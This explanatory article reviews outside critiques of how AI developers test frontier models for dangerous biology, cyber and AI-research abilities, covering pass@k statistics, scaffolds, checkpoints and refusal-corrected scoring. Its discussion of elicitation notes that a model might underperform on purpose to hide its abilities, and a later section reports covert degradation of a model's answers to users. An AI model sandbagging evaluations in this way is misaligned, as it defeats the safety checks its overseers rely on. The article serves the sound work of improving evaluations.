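# Independent critiques of capability elicitation in frontier AI system cards, 2024 to 2026

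## How a system card concludes that a model lacks a dangerous capability

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document an AI developer publishes with a new model to report how it tested the model, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. Much of a typical card deals with everyday matters such as refusals, bias and factual errors. A smaller part covers abilities that could contribute to mass harm, chiefly helping people make biological weapons, breaking into computer systems and speeding up AI research itself. Until recently, developers usually concluded that the model was not good enough at any of these to be dangerous. Since 2024, people outside the companies have argued that many of the tests were too weak to support that conclusion, or that the companies never explained how the test results supported it.

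The critics are few. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) makes the broadest case. It is by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that follows what AI companies do about safety. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024), by Luca Righetti, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, criticises one set of biology tests. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Other critics include Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress; METR, a research nonprofit; and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. METR and SecureBio also test models themselves, sometimes before release and with the developer's cooperation.

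### What a threshold sets off

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices with a basic technical background enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without a human when connected to the right equipment. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards reduce the risk enough. A Critical model must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

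Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) worked in much the same way before the company rewrote it in February 2026. A model that reached certain thresholds needed the protections Anthropic calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which cover the security of the model and the prevention of misuse.

A model below the threshold needs none of this. Righetti pointed out that OpenAI's "medium" rating of o1-preview for CBRN risk in 2024 committed the company to no special measures, whereas a "high" rating would have barred it from releasing the model immediately. For a long time, the argument that a model was safe therefore rested mostly on the verdict that it lacked dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said in April 2025 that its models' own limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

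A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability may have to pause some of its own work with the model and monitor the rest more closely. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its unreleased model Astra, and that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that fell short of stricter security rules. Eleven days later, many of those workloads were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and it estimated that monitoring uses about 20% of the computing power spent on running the monitored models. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical, the first time the company had done so for any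 model.

OpenAI has released models that it judged to have dangerous capabilities. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's verdicts on two models released in November 2026. Both were rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, and Astra alone was rated High in self-improvement. OpenAI still placed Sol below the High threshold for self-improvement and both models below the Critical threshold for biology. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) uses separate sets of tests for High and Critical biological ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May 2026, describes how the company's practices line up with outside rules, namely California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

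### From a trained model to a published verdict

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reduces the procedure to four steps. The developer works out how the model could cause harm, designs stand-in tasks (proxies) for that harm, tries to get the model to do them, and takes action if the model can. The real process involves more decisions, most of which appear in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), which covers two reasoning models from April 2025.

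A company has to choose which version of a model to test. Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and the company also teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Testing only the public version would measure those refusals along with the model's ability. OpenAI therefore tested intermediate checkpoints as well as the launch candidates, and trained a "helpful-only" version that answers every request. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that developers should also train a version specifically for the dangerous task, to see how capable someone could make it, and that they underestimate the risk by not testing such versions.

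Developers can't have someone build a bioweapon to check whether a model helps, so they use proxy tests. For biology, OpenAI used four: long-form questions about the stages of creating a threat, 350 virology troubleshooting questions, 108 questions about errors planted in laboratory protocols, and a multiple-choice set on tacit knowledge, which people learn only by doing the work. For cybersecurity, it used more than 100 Capture the Flag (CTF) challenges, in which the model has to break into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string, and two "cyber ranges", simulated networks that the model has to attack from beginning to end.

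*Setting prompts, tools and attempts.* For the CTF challenges, OpenAI gave the models a scaffold, which is software that let them run commands on a Linux machine stocked with hacking tools. It scored them by pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. Although any attacker could browse the web, OpenAI left out results with web browsing because the challenges were public and a model could look up the answers.

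With 12 attempts, o3 completed 89% of the high-school challenges, 68% of the collegiate ones and 59% of the professional ones. Neither model solved either scenario on the ranges, alone or with hints, but both models solved both scenarios once OpenAI gave them part of the solution as code.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI compares a model's results with "indicative thresholds", scores it fixes in advance as signs that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then considers all the evidence, not only these scores. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study such as laboratory trials. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found this version of the framework more sensibly structured than the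 previous one but underspecified.

The group determined that o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any area, so OpenAI did not have to write a Safeguards Report, though it added some protections anyway. OpenAI's policy is to publish the scope of testing, the evaluations and its reasoning for the release, but it reserves the right to redact or summarise.

### What a low score can mean

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, scaffolds or further training. It matters because a low score can come from a weak model or a weak test, and readers can't tell which from the score alone. Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that yields a lower score than a capable and motivated user could obtain. For example, a model may give up too early, or reach the right answer but write it in a format the grading program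 rejects, whereas a person using the model in practice would notice and try again.

OpenAI intends its tests to approximate the full capability that the attacker in its threat model could extract, with the best available scaffolds and the most capable settings. It also regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model. A lower bound can prove that a model has an ability, but OpenAI also uses the tests to conclude that a model lacks one, which requires an argument about how far above the bound the true ability might lie. OpenAI states that it takes the uncertainty into account, but it doesn't give a margin.

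How much elicitation is enough depends on the danger. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for misuse, testers only have to elicit more capability than attackers would. Testers can have an advantage because they can use a version of the model without safety training and train it further, while the public gets monitored access. For harm that a model might cause on its own initiative, there are no attackers to compare against. Testers would have to get close to the model's true limit, even though the model might be underperforming on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify a claim that testers have reached that point.

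### The two premises of a rule-out

A rule-out evaluation is a test whose failure a developer takes as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Righetti broke its logic into two questions, which he put to each of OpenAI's o1-preview tests in turn. With elicitation spelled out, they become two premises:

1. The test is clearly easier than the real dangerous task.
2. The model clearly fails the test, despite adequate elicitation.

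If anyone who could do the dangerous task could also pass the test, and the model cannot pass the test, then the model cannot do the task. Barnett and Thiergart state the requirement on the test more strictly, saying that passing it must be necessary for doing the dangerous task, with no other route that the testers failed to foresee. Their follow-up paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), presents the step from "did not show it in tests" to "probably cannot do harm with it" as one of the two premises on which safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe, often rely.

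Suppose a parent wants to know whether a four-year-old could get into the bathroom medicine cupboard. She puts a tin of biscuits on a kitchen shelf that is lower than the cupboard and has no latch. The child does not get the biscuits, so she decides the medicine is out of reach. Her conclusion assumes that the biscuits are easier to reach than the medicine, and that the child clearly failed to get them despite having a fair chance. The first assumption fails if the cupboard hangs over the bathtub, since standing on the rim may make the cupboard easier to reach than the kitchen shelf. The second fails if she had moved the kitchen chairs away, watched for only two minutes, or told the child not to touch the tin, in which case the result mostly reflects obedience rather than reach. It is also hard to call the result a clear failure if the child got a hand on the tin and knocked it over.

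Passing such a test does not show that a model is dangerous, because the test was meant to be easier than the real task, but the developer can no longer use the result as evidence that the model is safe. Critics and developers call a test saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates safe from dangerous ability. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a variant of the model without biological classifiers scored about 61% on a virology test with an expert baseline of 21.6%, so the test could not rule out a dangerous capability.

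The o3 card contains a good example of this reasoning and a poor one. On the cyber ranges, the attacks used known techniques and one scenario was deliberately easy, yet the models failed even with a rough plan. This comes close to satisfying the two premises, as long as a better scaffold would not have changed the outcome. The poor example is OpenAI's use of the professional CTF challenges. OpenAI said neither model could "sufficiently succeed" at them, but a score of 59% is not a clear failure unless the company has said what score would have been enough.

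In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

### Three charges

In June 2025, Stein-Perlman argued that the companies' evaluation reports mostly do not support the claims the companies base on them. He makes three criticisms, which people tend to conflate. The main one is that the companies do not explain why results that often look strong should indicate safety. The other two are that they under-elicit their models and that they share too little for an outsider to tell how badly.

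Stein-Perlman is right that OpenAI did not explain why o3's biology results fell short of danger. On questions about faulty protocols, the strongest version OpenAI tested beat the median of 19 PhD scientists (42%) but not their consensus (54%). On tacit knowledge, both models in the system card beat the 80th-percentile expert (63%) but not the consensus (80%). Stein-Perlman summarizes such results as matching or substantially outperforming the expert baseline, which is fair if the baseline is an individual expert but wrong if it is the consensus. Better elicitation could only have raised the scores, so it would not have helped justify the "below High" verdict. That verdict needed an explanation all the more because OpenAI wrote in the same card that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

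Google DeepMind may well be right that its model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. Stein-Perlman grants that the test scores are low enough to suggest this, but objects that the company does not state its thresholds or what would change its mind. The gap is plainer in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which gives no figures for tests on three simulated networks and says only that the model generally did better than a predecessor that had already passed two of the three.

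His best example of a test that really was weak comes from Meta. When other researchers repeated some of its cyber tests with better elicitation, one set of scores rose from 5% to 100%. He notes that the model still did not have dangerous cyber abilities, so Meta's conclusion was correct even though its reasoning was wrong.

The charges also differ in how easily an outsider can prove them. Anyone who reads the card can see that an explanation or a number is missing. To show that a test was weak, somebody usually has to rerun it under better conditions, and few people have the access or the money. Stein-Perlman calls his own examples of bad elicitation cherry-picked, because the public record does not allow a systematic study. Under-elicitation is therefore the least well supported of his charges as a claim about the whole industry, though it has the most dramatic examples. The missing explanations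 are better documented and ought to be easier to fix. He thinks it should be easy for a company to publish its results, how it interprets them and what would change its mind, but he concedes that better elicitation and real outside accountability would take more resources.

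## How attempts, tools and scaffolds change a score

The best-known evidence of under-elicitation is three low scores that were much higher under other conditions. Meta's hacking test gave a score of 5%, and Google security researchers got 100% when they reran it. METR's score for a Claude model was more than twice Anthropic's on the same four research tasks. Google DeepMind's only AI research score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it. Stein-Perlman lists all three under "dubious elicitation" in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, but they didn't all rise for the same reason. Elicitation in the proper sense raises a score by getting better work from the model, but a score can also rise because the tester counted the same work differently.

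### Attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can fail a task and then solve it on the next try. The pass@12 that OpenAI used for its hacking challenges is one case of a general measure, pass@k, for any number of attempts k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts at a task, ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success (pass@10) is about 65%. A developer could correctly report the model's score as either 10% or 65%.

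Testers don't know p. They run the task n times, count c successes and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no success. Suppose a model succeeds twice in 20 runs. Of the 184,756 ways to pick ten of those runs, 43,758 contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@10 is 76%. Putting the observed 10% into the first formula would give 65%, but that shortcut comes out too low on average.

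The jump from 10% to 65% applies to a single task. A model that averages 10% over ten tasks may always solve one and never solve the other nine, in which case more attempts would not raise its score.

Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. A hacker usually can, because the program crashes or the hidden string appears, but a novice with ten different answers to a question about a laboratory protocol cannot, so pass@10 overstates how useful the model is to them. More attempts may still help if there is a way to choose among them without an answer key. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) includes some examples from other companies. On a 2025 mathematics competition, xAI's Grok 3 scored 77.3% with one attempt and 93.3% with the majority answer from 64 attempts. On a set of hard science questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 78.2% to 84.8% when Anthropic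 drew several answers and used an internal scoring method to choose between them. Grok's pass@64 must have been at least as high as its majority-vote score, since the majority answer can be right only if at least one attempt is.

Ten attempts may be far too few to show what a model can do for attackers who can check their own results. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Assuming 300 attempts, a test with ten would have recorded no success about 94% of the time, while an attacker who paid for 300 could expect two exploits. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with a later model, Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

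### Runs

The number of runs is separate from the number of attempts a model gets. A tester who runs a task 20 times and reports the average still measures single-attempt performance, but with less noise.

When a model is run only a few times, failing every run is weak evidence that it can't do the task. If its true success rate is p, it fails four times in a row with probability (1 − p)^4, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 53%. Four failures out of four are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that solves the task more often than not. Google ran 50 trials of each of its eleven tests of situational awareness, meaning the model's ability to work out and use facts about its own deployment, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed every trial on eight of them. For 50 failures out of 50, the same calculation puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 6%, so those results are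 far more informative than four failures would have been.

However, more runs do not fix a bad set-up. If the prompt prevents the model from reasoning, or the scaffold lacks a tool the model needs, a thousand failed runs will give a precise estimate of how the model performs under that restriction, but not of what it can do without it.

### Reasoning and tools in CyberSecEval 2

Meta's CyberSecEval 2, published in 2024, is the clearest case of such a handicap. Two of its tests concern memory bugs in C++ programs. In the "buffer overflow" test, the program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, overwriting neighbouring data. The model had to find an input that exploits this to make the program print a score it could never print in normal use. It received the source code and had to reply with a single string in a fixed format. Meta did not let it write out its reasoning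 first (chain-of-thought) or run the program. The models did badly, and Meta concluded that, in their present state, they were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), two researchers on Google's Project Zero security team, thought the test unrealistically hard. People who look for such bugs form a guess, try it, see what the program does and adjust. Their system, Project Naptime, let a model do the same. It could browse the code, run Python scripts, watch the program in a debugger and submit an answer for automatic checking, with up to 16 steps in each attempt. They also reran Meta's original prompt with more attempts, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. These are the buffer overflow scores of GPT-4 Turbo, which had scored 0.05 in Meta's paper:

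| Set-up | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Project Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the widely cited rise from 5% to 100% came from elicitation. Reasoning and tools raised the score from 0.02 to 0.71 without extra attempts. Twenty attempts without reasoning or tools reached only 0.20, and all the successes were partial solutions, so Glazunov and Brand expected that approach to level off at about 0.50.

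Glazunov and Brand retested two of OpenAI's GPT models, including the one in this example, and added two Gemini models. They tested none of Meta's own models, so the experiment discredits Meta's test but does not measure how far Meta underestimated Llama. Not every model gained as much. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 with Naptime and 20 attempts, compared with 0.19 with Meta's prompt. Weaker models had trouble chaining several tool calls, and some apparently failed to identify the task. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached only 0.26 in 20 attempts under Naptime, but its score rose to as much as 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence to the prompt telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

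The second test, "advanced memory corruption", required the model to make a program crash, and its results are harder to interpret. With one attempt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 under Meta's conditions and 0.32 once the researchers compiled the programs with a tool that makes memory errors crash reliably. The score rose because the original setup had failed to count some successes, not because the model had become better at finding bugs. Adding Naptime's reasoning and tools raised the single-attempt score only slightly, to 0.36, but the 20-attempt score was 0.76 with them and 0.42 without. Glazunov and Brand then found that some of the programs had an unintended flaw that was much easier to trigger. With that flaw removed, the 20-attempt scores fell to 0.55 and 0.32, so quoting only the 0.76 would overstate what the model could do.

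Meta listed the lack of chain-of-thought and tools as a limitation in the next version, CyberSecEval 3, and kept the same method.

Glazunov and Brand did not think they had found a dangerous model either. They thought these systems still needed substantial progress before they could matter to security researchers' daily work, because a benchmark program always contains a bug, while researchers have to search real software for places where one might be. But they objected that a test on which every model scores near zero could miss a breakthrough. In October 2024 Big Sleep, the successor to Naptime, found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine (Google Project Zero, 2024). Meta's scores from a few months earlier had given little sign that models were getting close to finding such a flaw in real software, though one bug hardly disrupts cyber defence.

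### DeepMind's recalculated score

RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) is METR's set of seven machine-learning tasks that take a skilled person several hours each. In one, the model has to speed up a training script without changing the result. A score of 0 matches the poor but working solution the model starts with, and a score of 1 matches a good solution by the task's author, though higher scores are possible. DeepMind ran five of the tasks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and left out two that need internet access, which DeepMind does not allow for security reasons.

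METR uses an unusual scoring method. It gives an agent a hypothetical total of 32 hours, to spend on a few long runs or many short ones, and counts the best run. According to its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), DeepMind did 24 two-hour runs, drew random samples of 16 (32 hours in total) and took the highest score in each sample. DeepMind repeated this process to get an average and a margin of error. It did the same with 45-minute runs, of which 43 fit into the budget.

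Reporting the best of several attempts can raise a score substantially. Suppose a model scores 0.8 in 10% of runs and 0.1 in the rest. Its average score is 0.17, but in 16 runs it has an 81% chance of scoring 0.8 at least once, so its expected best score is 0.67.

DeepMind's real figures moved by about as much. According to Stein-Perlman, it first reported about 0.15. In its updated model card of May 2025, Google gave 0.73 and explained that it had corrected the result by recalculating it with METR's methodology. Google mentioned no new prompts or tools, so the change seems to come only from scoring. Stein-Perlman also describes it as a recalculation, and concludes that reporting choices make a huge difference. He is right, but that makes the case a poor example of under-elicitation.

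The best-of-many score is reasonable for this benchmark because in most of the tasks the agent can see its score as it works, so a user could keep the best run. In one task, an experiment on how model performance grows with size, the score is hidden from the agent. DeepMind used the average for that task because a user couldn't tell which run was best.

DeepMind handled the new number less well. The May card still put the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance and still ruled out a significant speed-up of AI research because of "poor median performance". Two months later, *Gemini 2.5* reported that the model's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions. DeepMind reached the same verdict, but now argued that the model was below its alert threshold. It had set this threshold above human performance because it would expect AI to catch up with people first on short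 tasks that need little context. That reasoning is sensible for RE-Bench, but the report describes the threshold only as a specific average score across the tasks, so a reader cannot tell how far below it the model scored.

### Anthropic's RE-Bench score

In February 2025 Anthropic ran four RE-Bench tasks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor, a revised Claude 3.5 Sonnet often called 3.6. Anthropic reported in the system card that the new model averaged 0.24, well below human performance. The older model scored 0.21, and Anthropic described the improvement as within the noise. According to Stein-Perlman, METR had previously measured 0.51 for the older model on the same four tasks. Anthropic wrote that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of "internal infrastructural differences", which it hoped to reduce.

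This explains little. Stein-Perlman assumes it means Anthropic's elicitation was worse, though he allows there may be a good reason for that. There are at least two other possibilities.

One possible explanation is that the hardware caused the difference in scores. Anthropic's engineers later found that hardware alone can change scores on multi-step coding tasks by up to 6 percentage points, which is often more than the gap between the leading models, according to gu-log's blog post *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026). RE-Bench may be more sensitive to hardware than the tests Anthropic used, but it would have to be about five times as sensitive to explain the 30-point gap between 0.21 and 0.51.

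The scoring method is the more likely explanation. METR's published method counts the best of many runs, whereas Anthropic reported an average. The same change of method raised DeepMind's score almost fivefold, which is more than the 2.4-fold gap between METR and Anthropic. If the 0.51 is a best-of-many figure, as METR's method suggests, scoring could account for the whole gap. Google's card contains nearly the same caveat about "differences in internal infrastructure", and the difference that mattered there was how the runs were combined into a score.

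None of this shows that Anthropic's elicitation was adequate. METR has also measured both models by their time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. It got about 29 minutes for the older model (margin of error 13 to 58) and 54 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (28 to 89). Anthropic had seen almost no improvement between them, so its set-up may have concealed one. But METR used a different scaffold for each model, which may explain part of the difference, and the margins of error overlap. Anthropic's samples were also small, with only four runs on one of the tasks.

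Anthropic published an RE-Bench figure less than half of METR's without discussing METR's figure or giving a usable reason for the difference. It could have applied METR's calculation to the runs it already had, as DeepMind did three months later. The gap between the two figures does not show whether Anthropic under-elicited its model, or by how much.

### From ten attempts to one

Anthropic once had a good argument for counting more than one attempt. In a passage that Stein-Perlman quotes, the company planned to treat a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because "a model passing a task 10% of the time can likely be easily improved". By this reasoning, an occasional success shows that a little more work will make the model reliable, whether or not the user can spot the right answer among the attempts.

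For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used single-attempt success rates instead. Its main test of research ability was 42 software problems from the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified, each of which would take an engineer more than an hour. The threshold was an average success rate above 50%. The model solved an average of 9.65 problems over 20 attempts, or 23%.

The model's result under the old rule would depend on how those successes were spread across the problems. If it solved the same few problems every time and no others, its pass@10 would also be about 23%. If it had a 23% chance on every problem, its pass@10 would be about 93%. The actual figure must lie between these two, and the published average isn't enough to determine whether it is above the 50% line.

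The calculation is possible for another task, in which the model had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. Anthropic set the threshold at 20% of trials succeeding. The model succeeded in 4 of 30 (13%), which the company noted was close. By the estimator above, that result implies a pass@10 of about 82%, so the model would very probably have passed under the earlier rule. Thirty runs are also too few to be sure that it failed under the new one, because a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would get four or fewer successes about a quarter of the time.

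The card's chapter on these tests does not explain the change. One argument for it is that Anthropic's threshold required the model to "reliably" do most software tasks, and a model that succeeds one time in ten is not reliable. An average over single attempts is the natural measure of what a model can do today without further improvement. But the old argument was about what it might do soon, after some easy improvement, and a company that wants to rule out a danger for the months after release needs to address that. Anthropic also did not use single attempts throughout the card. It counted between 5 and 30 attempts at each cyber challenge and used the best of several answers in its biology tests.

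Anthropic also had to choose which result to count from each run. In one of its in-house tasks, the model had to make a training program faster, and the best expert version was about four times as fast as the starting code. One run reached more than seven times the starting speed, then broke its own working version and finished slower than it began. Anthropic's chart shows the highest speed reached in each run, so this run counts as a success, though it would have counted as a failure if Anthropic had used the final state.

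### Scaffolds and token budgets

In guidelines published before most of these disputes, METR (2024) recommended that testers give a model the best scaffold and tools available, or at least chain-of-thought reasoning and a command line. CyberSecEval 2 provided neither. METR said its recommendations were only informed guesses, because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way. Later measurements suggest that these basics matter enormously and that the effects of further effort are much less predictable.

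A token is a short piece of text, and a token budget limits how much a model can read and write during a task. Too small a budget cuts off runs that might have succeeded. In the Naptime experiments, doubling the number of steps from 16 to 32 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the memory corruption test from 0.60 to 0.76. But a larger budget does not always help much. In June 2025 METR tested six Chinese models on 131 tasks, eight times each, with a limit of 8 million tokens per run for two of them and 2 million for the rest. Based on a preliminary look at how performance grew with tokens used, METR expected only one of the six to benefit substantially from a larger budget. Anthropic varied how long Claude 3.7 Sonnet could think before answering four sets of laboratory biology questions and saw an improvement only on the set about errors in protocols.

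Scaffolds are harder to assess, because nobody knows how good the best possible one would be. METR spent about one working day on elicitation for each of those six models, less than it had spent on some earlier ones, and acknowledged that other scaffolds might do much better. In 2025, Google noted that an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, now scored significantly higher on the company's hacking challenges than first reported. It attributed the increase to further training and a better scaffold, without separating their effects.

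RE-Bench is no longer much use for testing whether a better scaffold would raise a model's score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on run logs released by METR, gives pass-or-fail success rates of 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are not on the same scale as the early 2025 scores of 0.24 and 0.51, but a better scaffold could add almost nothing to 97%. The contents list of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 still includes the hard SWE-bench problems among the tests of AI research ability, but no longer includes RE-Bench.

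## Which model was tested, and what refusals and cheating do to its score

Better tools and more attempts do not help if a score measures something other than the released model's ability. The developer may have tested an earlier checkpoint, or the model may have refused to answer or reached the right answer by breaking the rules of the test. Early checkpoints and refusals usually make a model look weaker than it is. Cheating makes it look stronger, but correcting for it can make the model look too weak.

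### The checkpoint behind o1's scores

In December 2024, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 with a system card in which o1 often did worse than o1-preview. The analyst Dylan Patel asked publicly what OpenAI had done to make the model worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well. Roon said that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way" and that it was unclear why OpenAI had not communicated this better. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reproduces the exchange. Mowshowitz had drafted a whole review of the card before he learned that much of it concerned a different version. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and had received no substantive answer two days later.

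roon also explained why OpenAI had not rerun the tests. Progress was so rapid that the company had to write more and more of these cards, and the danger tests served to certify that models were not dangerous rather than to show off their abilities. But certification is the one use for which a weaker checkpoint will not do. A company that advertises with a weaker version's scores merely undersells its product. If it uses the same scores to conclude that the product is safe, it has only shown that some other, weaker model failed the test.

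Mowshowitz's criticism therefore holds, though the error probably changed little in practice. OpenAI rated o1 medium for persuasion and CBRN risk and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Mowshowitz thought o1 might have deserved a medium in more areas but would have been surprised by a high, and only a high rating would have held up the release. He wrongly assumed that METR had tested the final o1. METR had also worked with an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI disclosed in the card. METR judged about 70% of the failures it saw to be probably spurious, including cases where the model did not use its tools correctly. A checkpoint bad at following instructions could easily fail in that way.

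Testing an earlier version can be reasonable, because a trial with human participants cannot start again each time training produces a new checkpoint. Anthropic was more open about this than OpenAI in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version for its biology trials with experts and for some automated biology tests. It disclosed in a footnote that it had not directly compared this version with the final model but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. It could have tested this expectation by running both versions on one of its other biology tests that the final model answered without refusing.

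### Refusals in SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5

A model that could score high can score 0 if it refuses to answer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave long-form biology questions to gpt-oss, a model OpenAI was about to release for anyone to download. The ordinary version scored 0 because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to comply and to do better at biology, the model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

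SecureBio ran into refusals when it tested two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block biological content from outside the model, but the model could still refuse of its own accord. On four sets of written questions it hardly ever did. SecureBio reported these results for the later checkpoint:

| Test | Score | Questions refused |
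|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | none |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | none |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Bio | 53.2% | 4.9% |

The virology score was the highest SecureBio had recorded for any model. GPT-5.5 outperformed the human experts on all four tests, except for one person who had answered only two questions on World Class Bio. The refusals give no real reason to doubt these scores, and none of the scores could support a claim that the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

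The tests that required the model to work with software were less conclusive. On ABC-Bench, a set of three tasks, GPT-5.5 matched or beat its predecessor GPT-5.4 and beat the median expert, but it set no records. It refused one of the tasks, wholly or partly, in 23% of runs. On ABLE, a set of nine protein design tasks, it refused so often that SecureBio found it difficult to conclude anything from the few remaining runs. Three biologists also spent about 22 hours talking with the checkpoints, and two of them could not find the limits of the model's knowledge in their own fields because it kept refusing. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the refusals. It concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan something dangerous remained a critical concern.

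SecureBio tried to allow for refusals with *refusal-corrected* scoring, which drops the refused questions and grades only the rest. Suppose a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the others right. Its raw score is (1 − r)a, and its corrected score is a. What the tester wants to know is how the model would do if it answered everything:

ability = (1 − r)a + rb

Here b is the share of the refused questions that the model would have got right, which nobody observes. Using the corrected score means assuming that b equals a, which would be sensible if the model refused questions at random. But a model refuses the questions that look most dangerous, and those may be harder or easier than the rest (the selection problem). Without assuming that b equals a, the tester knows only that the model's ability lies between (1 − r)a and (1 − r)a + r, a range of width r, the share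 of questions refused.

On World Class Bio, GPT-5.4 had a corrected score of 57.2% but refused about 16% of the questions, so its score could be anywhere from 48% to 64% if it had answered them all. SecureBio ranked it above GPT-5.5, which scored 53.2%, but GPT-5.5 could be the better of the two. Claude Opus 4 also ranked above GPT-5.5 on the pathogen test, but it refused more than 90% of the questions, so its ability on the full test is almost unknown. SecureBio's charts rightly mark such scores with a warning sign.

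Another flaw in SecureBio's correction is that it leaves out every run containing a refusal, even if the model completed the task. On ABLE, GPT-5.5 often output a refusal and then continued anyway, sometimes completing the task. On one task, every run contained a refusal, so no runs remained for the corrected score, although the raw score was above zero.

### Hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

The refusals in SecureBio's test were visible, but on 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that users could not see. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. If Fable's filters detected a request about cybersecurity or biology, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. For requests about developing frontier language models, Anthropic would weaken Fable's own answers without telling the user,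 for instance by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original passage from the system card, in which Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

That month, the AI researcher Sayash Kapoor complained that outside testers could no longer tell whether Fable had failed a task or Anthropic had blocked it. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that others objected to the secrecy itself. Within about a day of the release, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it for weaknesses,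 so it has to be robust. Anthropic said an invisible one could be narrower, which had allowed it to release the model quickly with few false alarms. It called this "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, as with flagged biology requests.

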